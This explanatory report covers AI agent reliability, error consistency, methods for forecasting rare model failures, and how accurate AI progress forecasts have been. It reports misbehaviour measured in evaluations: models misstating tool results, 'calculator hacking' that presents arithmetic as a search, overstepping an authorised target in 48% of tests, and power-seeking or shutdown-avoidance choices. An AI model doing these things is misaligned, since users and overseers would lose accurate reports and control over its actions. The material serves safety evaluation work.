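Human success rates did not fit the formula. People completed about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. (Ord's essay gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, which is the formula's result for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

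### Why long tasks go better than the half-life predicts

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Every model had a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates at every length, but their k had changed little. The table shows what these values imply for a 50% time horizon of 12 hours.

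| Forecast | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% reliability | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% reliability | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Success rate on 24-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success rate on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The half-life formula is therefore too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The half-second figure is an extrapolation, since none of the tasks is that short, and it shows how far off such curves can be outside the range of the data. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the formula with k, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% time horizon 20 times as long. He slightly prefers the formula with k because it is more plausible in principle, but concludes that 99% time horizons are deeply uncertain. METR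 doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

One possible reason for a falling failure rate is that the agent gets better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as it goes on, perhaps because it understands the task better. Repairing a constant share of mistakes lengthens the agent's half-life but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Suppose a task has ten parts and the agent has a 6.7% chance of making a serious mistake in each. If every mistake is fatal, it completes the task half of the time. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, it succeeds 87% of the time, and its half-life is about five times as long.

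Mistakes can also cluster. For example, an agent that misunderstands the instructions may get every part of the task wrong. If all the mistakes in the ten-part example occurred in the same attempts, the agent would complete the whole task 93% of the time, although its failure rate on each part would still be 6.7%.

Even if every task has a constant failure rate, mixing easy and hard tasks can make the average failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 48 hours on half of the tasks and three hours on the other half. It would succeed on 45% of 12-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that figure would predict a 4% success rate at 48 hours, but the actual success rate would be 25%, nearly all from the easier half. GPT-5's results varied so much between tasks of similar length that some of this mixing almost certainly affects METR's data.

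The fitted curves cannot separate these explanations because they are based on how often attempts at short and long tasks succeed, not on when the failed attempts went wrong. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to find the decisive mistake in each failed run, or interrupt runs partway and measure how often different continuations succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested one kind of recovery by making 20% of tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But according to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retried each failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2% of all calls would have failed permanently. That would make the test milder than the 20% figure suggests. An agent is also told when a server error occurs, but it may have no sign that it has misread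 a document.

### How much of the error is inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail in the same way each time or differently from run to run. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For a task that either succeeds, with probability p, or fails, the error 1 − p is the sum of a bias term, (1 − p)², and a variance term, p(1 − p).

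Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore fail in very different ways. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will usually succeed on a second attempt where the first failed, and its error-incoherence is 90%. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has an error-incoherence of zero. For GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, METR's rough thirds imply an error-incoherence of about 17%, so most of its error came from tasks it consistently failed.

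The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA, MMLU and a set of safety tests. The models also repaired real software in SWE-bench, and the researchers recorded which automatic checks each repair passed. In every setting, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

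Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain part of that pattern. To test this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning, and split the SWE-bench runs by number of actions. The longer half was still substantially more inconsistent, although average accuracy was similar in both halves.

Unusually long runs may be less consistent because the model has lost track of the task, rather than because extra reasoning makes it inconsistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Whatever the cause, someone monitoring an agent could treat an unusually long run as a warning that another attempt might end differently.

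Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size for the easiest questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest, although the trend for the hardest was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the exact levels may not apply to current agents.

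Combining answers reduces the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as it does for independent errors, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging an ensemble of weather forecasts has a similar benefit and also leaves the bias unchanged. An agent can try several solutions in separate copies of a program, but it cannot average over repeated attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

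### Failing easy questions some of the time

Long tasks include many small steps that a person would find easy, such as reading a label or following a formatting rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models handle such steps. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

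The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The top models scored 100% when the test required only some success within each family, so they did not simply lack the necessary abilities. Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a test requires several correct answers in a row, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row 89% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who needs every answer to be right.

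Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Failures are therefore somewhat easier to anticipate, since they are more likely when a task depends on images. For agents that work by looking at a screen, these mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent reads each screen correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of reading 50 screens without a mistake.

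That example probably overstates the risk on ordinary screens. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark contains more difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions would. The test also used single questions and excluded tools. An agent can sometimes look at the screen again and correct a mistake, but it can also act on the mistake before noticing it.

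## Can rare failures be forecast before they occur?

A mistake that a model makes in 2% of attempts soon shows up in testing, but one that it makes once in a million attempts may first appear after release. Developers can sometimes forecast how often a rare failure will occur, usually to within a factor of ten, but not when a particular one will happen. They can do this only if they know what kind of failure to look for and people use the model much as the testers did.

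### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose a model gives no bad answers in 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the model could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. After n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

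The same arithmetic shows how many conversations a test needs to catch a failure. If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). Because a single example is easy to overlook, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of failure only if the failure appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these stricter conditions, they needed 700,000 conversations to rule out new kinds of failure more common than about 0.003%.

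A developer can estimate the number of failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. A rate of 0.01% implies 100,000 failures in a billion queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) made this calculation from 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. How the models compared depended on the definition of failure, because the broader definitions also counted answers like gibberish or anything that was not a refusal. The calculation assumes that the 90 prompts are a fair sample of what people will ask.

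### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A simple count of failures doesn't distinguish tests the model nearly failed from those it passed easily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling its tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

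Elicitation probabilities capture this difference. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad answer and one with a 1 in a billion chance will both usually pass a single test, but the first is a million times riskier. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in much larger sets of queries than they had tested. Their method has five steps:

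1. Choose a behaviour to forecast, and draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p. For one fixed answer, this follows directly from the model's token probabilities. For a broader behaviour, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
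4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The fitted line has the form

ψ(n) = c + d log₁₀ n

where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and d come from the fit. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of only three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which this line is straight.

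Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score.

| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
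| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A baseline forecast that the worst query in use will be no worse than the worst in testing would give 0.01% for any number of queries. If the line holds, that is about 170 times too low for 100,000 queries. Extending a straight line through the logarithm of p would instead give forecasts that are too high, reaching 1% for the 1-in-10,000 query, 100% for the 1-in-100,000 query, and impossible values above 100% for rarer queries. The score ψ avoids values above 100% because p can only approach 100% as ψ increases.

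Small risks also add up over many queries. If people asked 100,000 queries from this example once each, the chance of at least one bad answer would be about 12%, although the 1-in-100,000 query has only a 1.7% chance of producing one.

The forecast is sensitive to errors in the measured probabilities. If the 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 3.9%. At 0.005%, the forecast would be 0.6%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it, since the ten highest scores in a sample depend partly on chance.

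### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write many queries seeking 19 kinds of harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a separate result for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

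A log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The baseline does badly because it relies mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

The straight-line forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

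No method could have made all of these forecasts exact, because the riskiest query in a set depends partly on chance. A random set of 100,000 queries has only a 63% chance of containing at least one as risky as the 1-in-100,000 level. Even a forecaster who knew the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. This takes little computation but leaves out the many other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. These probabilities were much larger than those in the other tests, which makes them easier to forecast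 in relative terms.

The researchers also tested failures that nobody had tried to provoke. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the test sample had led the model to prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

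### When the queries change

These forecasts all assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Angell and colleagues showed how much this can matter by having another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test with only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk.

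A person who wants a harmful answer can also keep rewording a refused request until it works. These queries are not random draws from any fixed distribution, so the straight-line forecast doesn't apply to them. Jones and colleagues did not study such users or any other change in the distribution. They also had to name each behaviour before they could measure its probability, so their method can't identify a failure that nobody has thought to test.

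Forecasts have so far covered fewer queries than models receive in real use. Jones and colleagues forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while companies' models answer billions. They expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking directly would require generating millions or billions of queries.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Sampling full answers is expensive when the bad ones are rare. At an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a model must write about 10,000 answers to produce one bad one, and far more for an accurate estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change:

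p ≈ (1/k) Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, hᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the probability of that answer under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original model. About 50 of 500 answers will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

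The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognises harmful answers correctly. Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%, with good results. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second set was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split left rewordings of the same requests in both.

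Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a different kind of rare output, one that very few inputs produce. Their models always chose the most probable token, so only the input was random. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token, and chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would produce the token less than once on average.

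Importance sampling worked best. The version tested searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples more of those, and corrects for the oversampling. Other methods estimate the probability without finding any input that triggers the token. One of these records the network's internal activity for each input, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

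Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't need a search. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. A dangerous behaviour that only a very specific input triggers might likewise be impossible to find by searching.

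A low estimate and a high one can have very different costs, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, emphasise. The Brier score is little help in comparing such estimates. For an event with a probability of one in a million, a forecast of zero adds an avoidable error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is a practical problem because searches for very rare events often find nothing. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

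They also tested a method that divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of the cases that reach each of six stages pass it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million, but a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the pass rate at each stage. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before choosing a method.

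Both studies used very small networks, with at most four layers, and considered only single tokens. A developer worried about one particular token could block it. More important failures involve long answers or sequences of actions, and nobody has shown that these methods can measure probabilities as small as one in a billion for those.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Companies with many users have a sample of real queries in past conversations with earlier models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used these conversations to forecast how new models would behave in ChatGPT. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the reply. A grading model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same grading model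 to real conversations with it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material. In the 13 cases involving such content, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

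The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test, because the researchers finalized them before looking at the real rates. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
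| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web search as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rates for GPT-5.2 also serve as a baseline forecast of no change. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. The researchers recorded an earlier set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then replaced it after improving the simulation. That earlier set didn't beat the baseline either.

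The largest error was in the last row, for "calculator hacking", the researchers' name for using the browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Because what users asked was unchanged, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

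Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, also gave useful forecasts for recent models. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. Few WildChat conversations resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents.

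Replaying an agent's work is also harder because the new model may run different commands. Letting it run them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. When a third model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it accurately forecasts how new agents will behave.

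OpenAI now uses these methods regularly. It estimated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on the company's internal coding work.

### Frequency, time and form

A failure rate, like a climate statistic, describes an average and can't show what will happen on a particular day. Suppose a model fails badly once in ten million conversations and has a million conversations a day. If the failures are independent, they will occur every ten days on average, but there is a 10% chance of one on the first day and a 5% chance of none in the first month. Forecasting even the average interval requires predicting how much people will use the model. A test of a million conversations before release would probably miss this failure.

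Failures may also cluster. If someone finds a wording that reliably produces a harmful answer and shares it, many people may use it within hours. Changes in ordinary use may also shift failure rates. Williams and colleagues found that a misbehaviour's rate typically varied more while the same model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the service may explain part of this variation.

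Replaying conversations can sometimes reveal what kind of failure will occur, as well as how often. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated search found the behaviour, although nobody had been tracking it when the model came out. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, found in hindsight, and the failure was fairly common.

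A forecast can also identify a type of failure that is rare on average without showing where it will be serious. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that in coding tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though still at a low rate. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards used in the released product.

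GPT-6 Astra failed in 0% of cases. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even in the same setting, 300 attempts with no failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

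## How accurate have published forecasts of AI progress been?

Most published forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have been too low. Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly close on average, but AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what the same forecasters expected. Forecasts of single achievements were the furthest off. In late 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated proof for one in September 2026. Nearly all of these forecasts were about what would happen by a given date, so forecasters also had to guess how much companies would spend and what methods they would find.

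### Early surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace has led a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the first round, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after the release of ChatGPT. Overall, the researchers seemed neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

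An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, concluded that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments on world events. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

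| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad multiple-choice test) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no questions, these probabilities give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Answering 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. The participants expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air than happened, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

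Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

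### Benchmark scores in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to predict AI benchmark scores a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Content | Starting score | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
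|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems scored on a different scale. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

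Some forecasts were too high. Cotra finished third in the survey, but she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. For FrontierMath, the median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus was 65.7% (Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 2024), which was 25 points too high.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first forecasts. The panel has more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Members of the public also answer the questions.

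In late 2025, the median expert in a LEAP survey predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The jump was less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score of 33% with a standard error of about 12 points. The four best earlier models solved only one each, but together they solved three different problems.

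In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted a best LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but he reports that the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, he had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

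Todd attributes part of his error to reading progress on a logarithmic curve as if it were linear. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If it keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 10% after another 18 months, but if it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 32%.

A score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep doubling. For higher scores, a forecaster can instead extend the growth in the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. The next table shows the FrontierMath scores someone at the end of 2025 would have predicted for the end of 2026 by assuming that 2025's progress would repeat.

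| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Same gain in percentage points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 79% | 96% |
| 24% (after o3) | 57% | 60% |

The best forecast in the table extends the odds from the score before o3. But the choice of starting score mattered more than the choice of scale, even though the two starting scores were only days apart. A forecaster had to decide whether o3's jump was a one-off or part of the trend, and could not tell from the scores alone.

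Cotra reduced the problem by starting from an average over many benchmarks. In January 2026 she predicted that the top score on Epoch AI's capability index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. That implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath, which she lowered to 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a scale. Her forecast was still too low, but by far less than Todd's, though she had several more months of results to work from.

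The index forecast is on track so far. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 161 as the current index in its own model. A straight line from Cotra's starting point to her forecast gives about 163. Over the same months, the FrontierMath score more than doubled.

### Time horizons

In January 2026, Cotra also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of just under five hours.

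By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and although that estimate was noisy, she had other evidence. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Agents had also built programs such as a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

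By autumn the best models were completing tasks about a working week long, the top of her January range. But her revised guess may be too high. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours at the end of September would grow to about 70 hours by the end of December.

Todd describes an error that would also explain Cotra's January forecast. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is reasonable when either trend might continue, but the figure will be wrong if either does. A time horizon that doubles every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's release would reach about 17 hours by the end of 2026, and one that doubles every four months would reach about 46. Cotra started from a little below 20 hours and raised her forecast to 24 because the recent pace might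 be faster.

LEAP's forecasters stayed closer to the old trend. In April and May 2026, the survey asked what length of task AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

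A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months is a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported for 2019 to early 2025. Todd had forecast about six hours, which is what doubling every four months would have given. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts were even more cautious in their longer forecast. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Under the old trend of one doubling every seven months, task length would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by about September 2027, so the median expert expected progress to slow.

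### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming at the leading company and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It includes many numerical predictions so that people can check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

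A pace of 50% means that a change took twice as long as predicted. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, $500 billion valuations arrived two months later, but OpenAI took six months to reach that value, about a third of the predicted pace.

The overall figure combines some very different results:

- **Benchmark scores:** The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but reached only 74.5%.
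- **Time horizons:** Progress was slightly faster than a central run of the writers' model, at 1.04 times the pace. A graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster curve. Measured against that curve, the pace was 0.66.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue times 12, reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Faster research:** The speedup that AI gave to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the writers had overestimated it at the start.

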